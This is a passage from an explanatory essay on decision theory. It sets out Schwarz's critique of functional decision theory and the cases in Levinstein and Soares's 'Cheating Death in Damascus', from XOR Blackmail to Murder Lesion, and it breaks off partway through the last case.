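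Schwarz adds that CDT agents also do better when they find the box empty. This depends on the predictor's rule for filling the box. Schwarz says, rather loosely, that she fills it if she predicts that the participant will take only one box. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, she fills it if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 *on seeing both boxes full*. Her prediction then doesn't depend on what the agent would do with an empty box, so an FDT agent who finds it empty takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does.

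### Procreation

Schwarz's third case is meant to show that FDT can make people worse off by both measures. A man wonders whether to have children, which he is sure would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, there is a significant chance that he would not exist, and he would much rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT he should have children. A causal decision theorist in his place reasons that he already exists, so he has no children and lives happily.

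The argument depends on how likely it is that the agent would not exist if FDT recommended having no children. Call this probability *s*, and suppose for illustration that not existing is worth 0, a miserable life 90 and a happy one 100. The FDT agent expects 90 if the function returns "have children" and 100 × (1 − *s*) if it returns "have none". He therefore has children whenever *s* is above 10%, and gets 90 where a CDT agent gets 100.

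The commenter who corrected the blackmail case objected that the father would have chosen differently, since nothing made his own existence depend on the choice. If it did, the grandfather must have faced the same choice, and so on back to some ancestor who had no such reason to have children. The objection would work if the son were certain about his father, because two people with different reasons give the function different inputs and need not get the same output. But Schwarz answered that the son only has reason to believe that the choices were the same, and with the values above, a probability of just over 10% is enough.

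Heighn, a LessWrong user who wrote a long rebuttal of the post, thought the comparison unfair because the FDT son shares a theory with his father and the CDT son does not. He proposed a version in which every father follows the same theory as his son. CDT fathers then tend not to have children, so most CDT sons never exist, while the FDT sons exist and are miserable. A critic of FDT replied in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that payoffs cannot show which theory is right when the world is rigged against one of them. If gangs beat up everyone who followed FDT, its followers would do badly, but that would not make the theory wrong.

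Heighn's version restores FDT's advantage, but Schwarz's main point still holds. Yudkowsky and Soares defend refusing blackmail by saying that an agent benefits from being the kind who refuses. The man in Procreation gains nothing from being the kind of agent who has children. He needed his father to be that kind of agent, and his father made his choice long ago.

### Changing what the agent wants

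Schwarz accepts that purely selfish people in a world like ours might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT, but he doubts that this is a reason to believe the theory. He thinks an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent would do better to keep CDT and change what the agent cares about.

In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma between clones, each gets one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish CDT agent confesses. If she cared about her clone's years as much as her own, she would count two years for joint silence and ten for every other outcome, so silence could never be worse than confessing and might be much better. Similarly, a blackmail victim with enough pride would rather be exposed than pay, and blackmailers who knew this would leave him alone. Schwarz credits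 the general idea to the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Simon Blackburn, who apply it to the evolution of moral feeling.

Heighn objected that this replaces the problem instead of solving it. Schwarz replied that he meant to replace it, since he was describing how to build an agent that does well. He also took back the word "insane" for FDT's verdict on the clones and called the case tricky, but he still thinks a selfish clone should confess. Both have a point. Different preferences would explain why evolution might produce people who cooperate and resist threats, but they do not tell a selfish agent what to do.

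An agent with these kinder preferences would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz was not worried by this in 2018, because such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. He was less sure in November 2022, after a commenter described an aircraft with three identical autopilots that act by majority vote. Schwarz replaced the autopilots with three human pilots who all know they have the same data. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, and they would disagree only if something had gone wrong, in which case it is better to divert. CDT therefore seems to tell each pilot to vote for diverting, so the plane diverts even when nothing is wrong. Schwarz called this perplexing "at first glance" and said it looked like a Newcomb-type problem that would be relatively easy to set up.

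### What the agent supposes

Schwarz withheld his recommendation for other reasons. He applies four standards to a philosophy paper, and he thought this one met only the standard of making a significant point. He believes it could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revision. He thinks the journal rejected it mainly because the presentation was not clear and accurate enough, not because the authors were outsiders. He published six of the complaints from his report and left out some smaller ones about particular passages and notation.

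Schwarz's longest objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares treat two different questions as the same. Causal decision theorists commonly evaluate an act by asking what would happen if the agent performed it. Yudkowsky and Soares often write as if an FDT agent asked the same question and got a different answer. On this version, she should take one box because, if she did, she would find a million. Elsewhere they have her ask what would happen if her decision function *returned* "one box".

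Schwarz says that if she is asking about her act, then FDT is a version of CDT with an unusual claim about what would happen, and that claim needs an argument. Suppose that box B is in fact empty. The sentence "if she took only box B, she would get nothing" is then true in ordinary English, because nothing she does affects what is in the box. The sentence also has what philosophers call a *backtracking* reading, on which one imagines that the past would have been different in whatever way would have led to the act. He allows, following the philosopher Terry Horgan, that she "would get a million" in this sense if the predictor is highly reliable. But the ordinary reading is still available, and the long-run earnings of one-boxers don't affect what an English sentence means.

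The blackmail problem rules out the idea that an FDT agent is asking about her act. She prefers refusing because, if her function returned "refuse", the blackmailer would probably not have written, in which case she would have nobody to refuse. If she were supposing that she *refuses*, every scenario she considered would have to contain a refusal.

This complaint also applies to the preprint. Yudkowsky and Soares explain their general formula for expected utility in terms of a scenario in which the agent performs an act, but define FDT by intervening on the output of a function. Schwarz's simple remedy was to drop every claim about what would happen if the agent acted differently and discuss only what would happen if FDT's output were different. Their recommendations would stay the same, but they could no longer say that causal decision theorists merely misjudge what would happen if someone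 took one box. They would have to argue that a rational agent should consider what would happen if her decision function had a different output.

### Probabilities from an impossible premise

Once the supposition is about the function, much depends on what follows from a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares are encouraged that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may be false. Schwarz notes that to prove there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept "if there were a largest prime, then Q" for any Q they can derive, however absurd. But in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. An FDT agent who reasoned this way would therefore have to accept every conditional about a different output, even that box B would then contain a round square, just as she would on Stalnaker and Lewis's account.

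He also worries that the agent's probabilities would break the laws of probability. Let S be the false statement "FDT returns 'two boxes' on this input". When the agent supposes S, she gives it a probability of 1. She presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, since she can't calculate anything if she doubts that 0 and 1 are different. But arithmetic entails that S is false, and the laws of probability require her to be certain of whatever follows from her certainties. She must therefore give both S and its negation a probability of 1, even though the two probabilities should add up to 1.

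Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid this with their graph, but only if it leaves out the arithmetic that determines what the function returns. They have no general rule for what a graph may leave out.

Schwarz's last worry about counterpossibles is how much else changes when the agent supposes that FDT returns a different act. Suppose FDT in fact returns B in one problem and B′ in another. When the agent imagines it returning A in the first problem, may she assume that it still returns B′ in the second? If not, she may choose an act in one problem because a different act would be good in the other.

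Yudkowsky and Soares do not answer this consistently. In the transparent Newcomb problem, they give the function separate nodes for a full box and an empty box, and the agent changes only the first. At the end of the paper, they describe a woman who hates exercise but badly wants to be fit. She goes to the gym this week because she thinks next week's decision is so similar that it will come out the same way. Her observations next week will be different, so by the formula that decision belongs to a different node, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for when to link two such nodes.

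Schwarz wondered why the authors wanted an impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose that she is *the kind of agent who chooses A* in this problem, which is possible even if false. This seems to work in Newcomb's problem, because a predictor who had studied a different kind of agent would have made a different prediction. It also gives what Schwarz considers the right answer in Procreation, because a son can imagine himself with a different character without imagining his father with one.

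Yudkowsky and Soares want two agents on opposite sides of the universe to count as linked if they happen to run the same decision function, even if they have no common history. If one of them only imagined being a different kind of person, the other would stay as she is. To treat their choices as one, an FDT agent has to imagine the function itself behaving differently. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore had a reason for their impossible supposition, but it also leads to the trouble in Procreation.

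Heighn did not discuss the technical complaints, which he thought irrelevant to his purpose. Schwarz replied that they matter because FDT, unlike CDT and EDT, is still an underdeveloped sketch rather than a theory. He doubted that anyone could spell it out properly.

### The conditions of Joyce's theorem

Schwarz says that decision theorists rely on intuitions about cases and on general arguments, above all representation theorems. He would have liked to know which of CDT's rules about preferences an FDT agent breaks, and to see a theorem for FDT, but he regarded both as optional. He objected because Yudkowsky and Soares claim to have a theorem already, namely Joyce's.

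According to Schwarz, FDT violates the first two conditions in Joyce's statement of the theorem. One is that the agent's probabilities must remain coherent when she supposes an act, and FDT's violation of it is the problem with S again. The other is that she must be certain of the act she supposes, so if she supposes that she refuses, she must be sure that she refuses.

FDT is far from meeting the second condition in the mechanical blackmail problem. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens a refuser 0.09% of the time, an FDT agent who supposes that her function returns "refuse" assigns a probability of 0.0009 to receiving a letter. She can refuse only if she receives one, so the probability that she refuses is also 0.0009, but the theorem requires it to be 1.

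The authors could repair this part. In a footnote to the preprint, they say they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a *policy*, or whole strategy. The policy "refuse if a letter comes" is certain on the supposition that she adopts it, whether or not a letter comes. But the theorem would then be about preferences between policies, and somebody would have to prove it in that form and deal with the problem of coherence. The claim that Joyce's theorem carries over to FDT as the preprint defines it looks wrong.

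### Which agents do better

Yudkowsky and Soares repeatedly describe FDT agents as "outperforming" others, but restrict the claim to fair dilemmas, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz asks what "depends" means. If it means that the agent's behavior is *evidence* for the outcome, then EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means something closer to causation, a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is not fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz says there may be a reading on which FDT agents do better in the long run in many fair problems, but that this reading is "tailored to FDT".

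The 2022 commenter suggested treating the thought experiments like software tests. Each would be a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and a decision theory would pass if it picked the highest-scoring strategy. He believed that FDT passes every test and its rivals do not. Schwarz replied that someone has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails every test in his post. Writing the thought experiments as code would force people to state exactly what the predictor does, which would have prevented some confusion over the $1 blackmail. But they would still have to decide whether to score an agent from the moment she sees the million or from before the prediction.

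A simpler case came from a discussion in the comments in 2020. On Monday Alice gives Fred $20, and on Friday she asks for $9 back, which he is free to refuse. Before paying him, she worked out what FDT would recommend to someone in his position on Friday. If the answer had been "keep the money", she would have given him only $10. If Fred follows FDT, he therefore compares $11 with $10 and returns the $9, whereas if he follows CDT, he keeps all $20. Schwarz added a link to this discussion in his main text, as another case in which CDT agents do better.

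Alice's payment depends on the output of FDT whoever Fred is. Although the case looks fair because she does not care which theory Fred follows, it therefore resembles the game built around a copy of an FDT agent, which Yudkowsky and Soares exclude. For that game, they suggested giving each agent a version built around his own theory and comparing the results. If Alice instead worked out what CDT recommends, she would give a CDT-following Fred $10 and he would keep it, ending up with $1 less than the FDT-following Fred in the original story. Which theory comes out ahead depends on the comparison, and the authors have no independent argument for theirs.

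Schwarz admitted that he could not prove his own measure to be the better one either. He would ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. Selfish CDT agents generally win by this measure, as one would expect, since CDT tells them to take the situation as given and choose the act with the best effects.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a related claim that does not depend on choosing a measure. As far as they know, FDT is stable in fair problems, meaning that an agent who follows it would not wish to switch to another theory. A LessWrong post, *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, disputes this, arguing that in some very simple games an agent who knew in advance that she would play would switch to UDT. An update to the post limits the criticism to the formulation in the paper, since the policy version that Yudkowsky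 and Soares prefer may escape it.

### Gauthier and Fisher

Schwarz said that FDT closely resembles two earlier proposals and that the manuscript mentioned neither. This is the objection that MIRI's staff accepted.

In his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, David Gauthier judges a disposition to choose before he judges a particular choice. He counts a disposition as rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other. Someone disposed to keep her agreements with others like herself may do better than someone who cheats whenever she would gain by it, because people who can tell the difference will deal only with the first. Keeping an agreement can then be rational even when breaking it would bring her more at that moment.

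Justin Fisher developed the other in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*. He points out problems in Gauthier's formulation, offers a more careful one and compares it with CDT. He thinks that the usual appeals to intuition give no strong reason to prefer either theory, which is close to what Schwarz says about blackmail. Fisher instead argues that his theory serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality better than CDT does.

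Fisher's theory obviously resembles FDT, but the paper could have used one difference between them. Fisher evaluates a disposition as of a "critical point", which in Newcomb's problem comes before the agent's visit to the predictor. When LessWrong users compared his theory with TDT, one asked what would happen if the predictor had based her prediction on a snapshot of the universe taken before the agent was born, when the agent had no disposition to evaluate. FDT avoids this difficulty because a function has the same output at every date, but that feature is again the source of its trouble in Procreation.

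The same discussion refers to an objection of Yudkowsky's, so he had apparently come across Fisher's theory. Another post on the forum, *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, mentioned that the view already had an advocate in academic philosophy. This makes it harder to attribute the omission to ignorance of the earlier work.

The preprint covers earlier work slightly better than the manuscript Schwarz describes. It lists Gauthier and the philosophers Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn among those who explored similar ideas, but does not explain how any of these ideas differ from FDT. It cites a 1994 article by Gauthier instead of the book, and does not mention Fisher.

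Two MIRI staff members commented on this in 2019. Buck Shlegeris found the philosophical criticisms of FDT unpersuasive, but he guessed that Schwarz's complaints about Fisher and Gauthier were entirely legitimate. Rob Bensinger said that the paper did a poor job of placing itself in the literature because its authors were AI researchers who knew the philosophy less well. He placed MIRI's work in a tradition that includes Gauthier and Meacham, whose members judge a theory of rationality by how well its followers do. If the paper had said so, a referee could at least have seen that the paper's standard of success had a history in philosophy.

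### The criticisms of CDT and EDT

Schwarz also thought the paper spent too long criticizing rival theories, and that most of the criticisms were unoriginal, superficial or mistaken. The authors write as if everyone agreed that CDT and EDT each give the wrong verdict in some cases. Schwarz does not know of any case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a verdict he would call problematic, and he suspects that Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, would say the same about EDT.

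Yudkowsky and Soares use problems such as the smoking lesion to argue against EDT. Schwarz replies that Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price have argued convincingly that an agent would have to be in a very unusual situation for EDT to give the wrong answer there. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to agreeing with him in the preprint, where they call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused", say that EDT's defenders can rightfully claim abuse, and recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

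One of the mistakes Schwarz lists is the claim that an EDT agent who is certain that she will do something must do it. The reasoning seems to be that she gives every alternative a probability of zero, which leaves its expected value undefined, so she chooses the only act that has a value. Schwarz notes that many writers on probability deny that such values are undefined, and he sees no reason to think that any number beats an undefined one. The preprint stipulates the result by defining EDT so that the agent does not consider acts with zero probability, but a defender of EDT can reject that definition.

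They have another argument that does not need zero probabilities. An agent chooses between $1 and $100, but there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose that she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be evidence that a ray has struck her, so it is worth about $100 − $1,000 = −$900, and under EDT she takes the $1. This is odd, but it depends on what she expects of herself. If she almost always took the $100, taking the $1 would be the evidence of a ray and would be worth about −$999, so she would take the $100. Under EDT, she can settle into either habit. A critic can fairly object that EDT ought to rule out the bad one, while a defender can ask how a sensible person came to expect that she would take the $1.

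The other mistake concerns CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say that causal decision theorists also rely on impossible scenarios, because they imagine the agent's body taking one box while her decision function still returns "two boxes". "Who says that?" Schwarz asks. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that her decision function returned "one box" and that she acted on it. Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms have worked out versions of CDT that don't use impossible propositions. The paper ignores almost all such versions in favour of Pearl's, which Schwarz considers comparatively sketchy.

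The authors are right that Pearl's method sets the act without changing the agent's predisposition, so the result is a person who acts against that predisposition. This is peculiar but not logically impossible, since a person's body can fail to carry out what her decision function returns, as it does when the cosmic ray strikes.

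## The argument of "Cheating Death in Damascus"

Yudkowsky and Soares relied heavily on Newcomb's problem and its relatives to defend FDT, but philosophers have disagreed about these problems for half a century. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares concede that a case on which intuitions differ so much can't settle the dispute. They instead look for cases where they expect nearly everyone to agree about what to do, and argue that EDT gives the wrong answer in one of them and CDT in several others. If FDT does better in these cases, they say, philosophers should accept its advice about Newcomb's problem too.

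"Cheating Death in Damascus" argues that an evidential decision theorist considers some correlations between her act and the world that she should ignore, while a causal decision theorist ignores some that she should consider.

### XOR Blackmail

The case against EDT is XOR Blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein had devised in 2015. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have infested her house. If it is true, the damage will cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor, who has found out whether it is true, writes to her demanding $1,000. He explains that he has sent the letter because exactly one of two things is true: either the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not. ("XOR" is a logician's abbreviation for "exactly one of the two".)

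Suppose the predictor is perfect. If the homeowner pays after reading the letter, her house must be sound and she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, the house must have termites and she loses $1,000,000. Under EDT she therefore pays. She would also pay a much less reliable predictor, because paying has the higher expected value under EDT whenever the probability of termites given that she refuses is more than 0.1 percentage points above the probability given that she pays.

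But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. Levinstein and Soares quote David Lewis's complaint that EDT endorses "an irrational policy of managing the news". A causal decision theorist refuses to pay, since paying leaves her $1,000 poorer whether or not there are termites.

An FDT agent refuses as well. The predictor has modelled her decision procedure, so what it returns makes a difference to whether she gets a letter, but it makes no difference to whether she has termites. If *p* is the probability of termites, Levinstein and Soares give the two options these values:

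U(pay) = −$1,001,000 × p − $1,000 × (1 − p)

U(refuse) = −$1,000,000 × p

Paying is worse by exactly $1,000, whatever *p* is.

This calculation subtracts $1,000 even when no letter comes. Someone who would pay gets the letter only if her house is sound, so being willing to pay costs her $1,000 × (1 − *p*) on average. Suppose ten of 1,000 homeowners have termites. If all of them would pay, the 990 with sound houses get letters and pay $990,000 in total. If all of them would refuse, only the ten with termites get letters, and nobody pays. The same ten houses have termites in both cases. The correction makes paying slightly less bad, but it is still worse than refusing unless termites are certain.

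Philosophers more often use the smoking lesion against EDT, but EDT's defenders have a well-known reply, the "tickle defence", which Levinstein and Soares associate with Ellery Eells. If the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a craving, a smoker can notice the craving before she decides. Smoking then gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion, so EDT allows her to smoke. Levinstein and Soares consider XOR Blackmail immune to this defence. The homeowner has no craving to notice, and once she has the letter, her payment or refusal itself correlates with the state of the house.

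A defender of EDT can answer that the homeowner already has the letter. Among people who have it, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. The defender can also agree that refusing is the better policy. A homeowner who follows EDT and decides before any letter arrives would commit herself to refusing, because that commitment is no evidence about termites. Joyce takes the same position on precommitment in Newcomb's problem. The EDT defender's position is consistent, but it implies that if one house in a hundred has termites, a homeowner who knows she would pay should be willing to spend up to $990 beforehand to keep the blackmailer from writing.

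### Death in Damascus

The first case against CDT is a story much older than decision theory. Armendt (2019) recounts in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that Allan Gibbard and William Harper told it in 1978, in the paper that introduced causal decision theory. Somerset Maugham had used it in a 1933 play, and versions of it go back at least to the ninth century. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

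Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, compiled weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if he is in the city listed in the book. In Levinstein and Soares's version, the predictions are perfect, the agent values her life at $1,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1.

Let *q* be her credence that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT her options have these values:

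U(stay) = $1,000 × (1 − q)

U(flee) = $1,000 × q − $1

Since Death predicts perfectly, *q* is also her credence that she will stay. If she is 90% confident that she will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. But as she becomes more confident that she will flee, she comes to expect Death in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better. If she were certain that she would end up in one city, the other would be the better choice under CDT.

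Joyce (2012) deals with such choices using a model of deliberation that comes from Brian Skyrms. On Joyce's view, an agent should act on an evaluation of her options only if it takes account of all the evidence that she can get for free and that bears on what her acts would cause. Her evaluations are themselves evidence of this kind. If fleeing looks better, she is more likely to flee, so Death is more likely to be in Aleppo. She therefore raises her credence that she will flee, though not all the way to certainty, and evaluates both options again. She repeats this until her credences stop changing, which happens when the options are equally good:

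$1,000 × (1 − q) = $1,000 × q − $1

This gives *q* = 1,001/2,000, or 0.5005. She ends up 50.05% confident that she will stay and 49.95% confident that she will flee, and she values each option at $499.50.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do then. Joyce says she may go to either city. Frank Arntzenius, who gave a similar treatment in 2008, thinks CDT ultimately tells her only what to believe, not which act is rational. Levinstein and Soares reject this because they want a decision theory to guide action. They assume she decides by flipping a mental coin, weighted to match her credences, whose result Death can foresee but she cannot. A 2017 workshop version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* defends the matching weights by arguing that an agent with accurate beliefs about herself who faced many such choices would stay about as often as she expected to.

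Such an agent pays $1 to die in Aleppo almost half the time. An FDT agent reasons that if her procedure returned "flee", Death would be in Aleppo and she would lose her life and $1, but if it returned "stay", she would lose only her life. She therefore stays, as does an EDT agent.

The forum post *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* claims that Joyce's version of CDT is already a partial version of FDT. It argues that adding an intermediate step, which should have no causal consequences, turns Joyce's version into FDT. If so, a follower of Joyce's theory would change her choice because of something the theory counts as irrelevant.

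On its own, the case does limited damage to CDT. The agent dies whatever she does, and CDT costs her at most a dollar. When she dies in Aleppo, it is also true, in the causal sense, that she would have lived if she had stayed in Damascus. Levinstein and Soares call this cold comfort to someone who knew all along that she would die, but they use another case to show what is wrong with CDT.

### Random Coin

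Random Coin comes from Arif Ahmed's 2014 article "Dicing with Death". Travel to Aleppo is now free, but a stranger offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can predict whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. If she buys it, she chooses her city by tossing it and has an even chance of surviving. If she doesn't, Death will be waiting for her in whichever city she chooses.

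Under CDT, staying is worth $1,000 times her credence that Death is in Aleppo, and going to Aleppo is worth $1,000 times her credence that he is in Damascus. The two values add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is $500 or more. The coin sends her to each city half the time, so using it is worth $500 minus its price, or $499. The better free option is therefore worth more than the coin whatever she believes about Death's location, and this holds for any price above zero.

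For an FDT agent, the coin is worth $499 and the free options are worth nothing, because Death would be in whichever city her decision procedure selected. She buys the coin, and so does an EDT agent. Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even a committed defender of CDT would refuse the coin.

*On Dicing with Death*, Lu's undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, defends turning down the offer. Lu accepts the calculation but asks why anyone would pay a stranger for a random choice when they could toss their own coin. The case works only if Death can foresee every way of choosing except the one for sale, so Levinstein and Soares stipulate that he can foresee the mental coin.

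Lu then asks how Death could foresee the agent's choice. Death might extrapolate from her past behavior, but she has never been in this situation before. He might simulate her deliberation, but the simulation would get stuck where the two cities are tied. Lu concludes that an agent may be unable to believe coherently that she is in this situation, in which case the situation can't count against CDT. But Lu's argument infers too quickly that no one can foresee what the agent can't. She breaks the tie somehow, and a being who could inspect her brain closely enough might know how she will do it even though she doesn't.

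Lu also suggests that the intuition in favor of the coin comes from a different case. A footballer is about to take a penalty against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of them by reading tiny movements of the kicker's muscles and face. She has a gadget that will randomise the direction of her kick but leave a small scar. Obviously she should use it, and CDT agrees, because the goalkeeper has not yet made his prediction. In a second case, he predicts the direction as soon as she steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that the gadget would then only give her a scar, and that Random Coin is like this second case.

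Some readers will share that judgement. But if the goalkeeper, with eyes closed, still saves 99% of ordinary kicks and only half of randomised ones, a player who doesn't use the gadget almost never scores. Anyone who would buy Ahmed's coin has the same reason to use the gadget, so the comparison won't persuade them. Lu grants that causal decision theorists do badly in Random Coin, if it is a genuine decision problem and the agent can't randomise for free, but blames the situation rather than the theory.

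Levinstein and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that Random Coin is a counterexample to CDT as Joyce and Arntzenius develop it, but that another version might recommend the coin. They want a single counterexample to every standard version.

### Death on Olympus

"Cheating Death in Damascus" adds a third destination to the original problem. The agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If Death has predicted the wrong place, she lives forever, which she values at $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she speaks with the gods afterwards, which is worth $1,501 to her. After the cost of the climb, dying there is therefore worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

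| Agent goes to | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Carl follows CDT. In every column of the table, both cities are better for him than Olympus, so Olympus is dominated. No beliefs about where Death is could make it the best choice, and revising those beliefs during deliberation can't help. Carl therefore goes to Aleppo or Damascus, where he dies and gets nothing. Levinstein and Soares know of only one possible exception among versions of CDT, an unusual one by Wolfgang Spohn that also recommends one-boxing.

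Fiona follows FDT. She treats Death's location as depending on the output of her decision procedure, so she considers only the diagonal of the table, where she gets $0 in Aleppo, $0 in Damascus and $500 on Olympus, and she climbs Olympus. An agent who follows EDT also climbs, because going to each place is conclusive evidence that Death will be there. Levinstein and Soares say that EDT gives the right answer here for the wrong reason, since it treats this correlation like any other. EDT's defenders may not mind, because EDT gives the answers that Levinstein and Soares want in Death in Damascus, Random Coin and Death on Olympus using ordinary conditional probabilities, without counterpossibles. XOR Blackmail is the only case in the article that counts against EDT.

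A causal decision theorist can reply that Fiona wasted her chance to live. Death had already decided to go to Olympus, so she would have got $1,000 by staying in Damascus, but she climbed Olympus for $500. Carl, who died in Aleppo, may wish he had stayed in Damascus, but he has no reason to wish he had climbed, because with Death in Aleppo the climb would have left him $1 down.

This is the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so anyone who accepts it there should accept it here. Death on Olympus is the article's most general counterexample to CDT, but it is therefore not the least controversial.

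The case raises a difficulty for CDT that Newcomb's problem doesn't. A causal decision theorist who faces an infallible predictor ends her deliberation expecting box B to be empty, values two-boxing at $1,000, and receives $1,000. Carl ends his deliberation evenly divided between the cities and values going to each at $500, although he knows he will get nothing in either. He can reply that the $500 measures how much good each act would do, given his present uncertainty about where Death is, and is not a forecast of what he will receive.

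### From the action to the algorithm

Levinstein and Soares trace these results to the possibilities that a causal decision theorist considers. Following Lewis and Joyce, they describe her as dividing her credence among *dependency hypotheses*. Each specifies, for every act open to her, what state the world would be in if she performed it. In Death in Damascus she takes two seriously: that Death will be in Damascus whatever she does, and that he will be in Aleppo whatever she does. She gives no credence to the hypothesis that he would be wherever she went, because she cannot now causally affect his plans.

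For each act, an FDT agent uses a hypothesis about what the world would be like if her *algorithm* returned that act, given her credences, values and observations as inputs. Death's prediction depends on the same algorithm, so she can be sure that he would be wherever it sent her.

The graphs have the same shape as those for Newcomb's problem, with Death's location in place of the prediction. Setting the act does not change Death's location, but setting the algorithm's output changes both the act and his location. FDT still recommends an act, rather than a choice of which algorithm to have.

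Death may predict the agent's choice by looking her up in his appointment book rather than by simulating her. Levinstein and Soares say that if she thinks the book is reliable, then its contents depend, in her view, on how her decision procedure behaves. This claim is too strong given their own example of a predictor who goes by eye color. A book could be accurate because its compiler modelled how people decide, or because he observed a physical trait that happens to correlate with a taste for travel. An FDT agent should treat the second kind of book like the lesion in the smoking problem. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that they need a general theory of when a prediction depends on an algorithm, though they think the agent can infer some of these connections from her conditional probabilities.

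An agent who isn't sure which graph is right can weight each by her credence in it:

U(a) = Σᵢ Σₛ P(Gᵢ) × P(s | doᵢ(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(o[a, s])

In Random Coin, for example, she might think that Death's book is unlikely to depend on her algorithm, and that if it doesn't, he is equally likely to be in either city. If *g* is her credence that the book depends on her algorithm, each free option is worth $500 × (1 − *g*), while the coin is worth $499 on both graphs. She should buy the coin if *g* is above 0.2%. So FDT can recommend the coin even to someone who strongly doubts that her decision and Death's are linked.

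Levinstein and Soares rely on subjunctive dependence for the link. They leave theories of counterpossibles and of similarity between algorithms to later work, saying that "it's clear what the dependency hypotheses should be" in every problem they discuss. That is reasonable for the cases about Death, which involve a prediction of the agent's choice. But their last two cases have no predictor, so it is much harder to say what depends on the algorithm.

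### Psychopath Button

In 2007 Andy Egan published a set of proposed counterexamples to CDT, including Psychopath Button. The agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She thinks the world would be much better without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and she would much rather live in a world with psychopaths than die. Egan thinks she should not press the button, and that CDT tells her to press it if she starts out believing that she is not a psychopath.

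Levinstein and Soares defend CDT here, at least in part. As a follower of Joyce's theory becomes more confident that she will press the button, she becomes more confident that she is a psychopath, and pressing looks worse. They give no numbers, but if a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to her, dying −90, and not pressing 0, then pressing is worth 0 when she is 10% confident that she is a psychopath. If learning that she will press would make her 95% confident that she is one, and learning that she won't would make her 1% confident, her deliberation ends with a probability of pressing a little under 10%. This is close to Egan's answer but not identical, since she may still press.

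Levinstein and Soares say that it is "less clear" how to model the case for an FDT agent, which is in tension with their claim that the hypotheses are clear throughout. They prefer a model on which being a psychopath consists in how one would act in various real and imaginary circumstances. The agent's algorithm determines how she would act, so it determines whether she is a psychopath. Fiona reasons that if she pressed a button that kills so many people, she would be a psychopath, so she never presses it. She can grant that she was born one way or the other and that nothing she does now can *cause* her to have been born differently.

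This reasoning is attractive and doesn't obviously need an impossible premise. Schwarz had suggested that agents suppose they are the *kind* of agent who chooses a given act, and someone who did this would also conclude that pressing goes with being a psychopath.

The model leaves open how much else changes when the agent imagines a different output. If a psychopath is someone who would act callously in many situations, then a single callous output makes a person a psychopath only if her outputs in other situations change with it. Levinstein and Soares need these outputs to change together in this case, but they have no rule for when outputs on different inputs do so.

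The answer also depends on the model. In a footnote, Levinstein and Soares mention another model, on which psychopathy bypasses the agent's reasoning and partly controls her actions directly. Her algorithm's output would then have no bearing on whether she is a psychopath. With the numbers above, an FDT agent who thought she had a 5% chance of being one would value pressing at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90, or 5, so her algorithm would return "press". FDT therefore gives Egan's answer if psychopathy is a pattern in how people decide, but may not if it is a condition that interferes with their decisions. A defender of FDT can say that these are different problems with different correct answers, though a critic can reply that people judge pressing to be irrational without asking how psychopathy works.

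### Murder Lesion

The last case, also Egan's, is harder for both theories. In Joyce's version, the agent has a gun aimed at a despot named Alfred and cares only about whether shooting will make her fellow citizens better off. If she shoots and hits him, life in her country improves, which is worth 10. If she misses, Alfred takes revenge, which is worth −30. Not shooting is worth 0.

She belongs to a population in which 20% of people have a brain lesion that strengthens their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, only 10% shoot, and they always hit.

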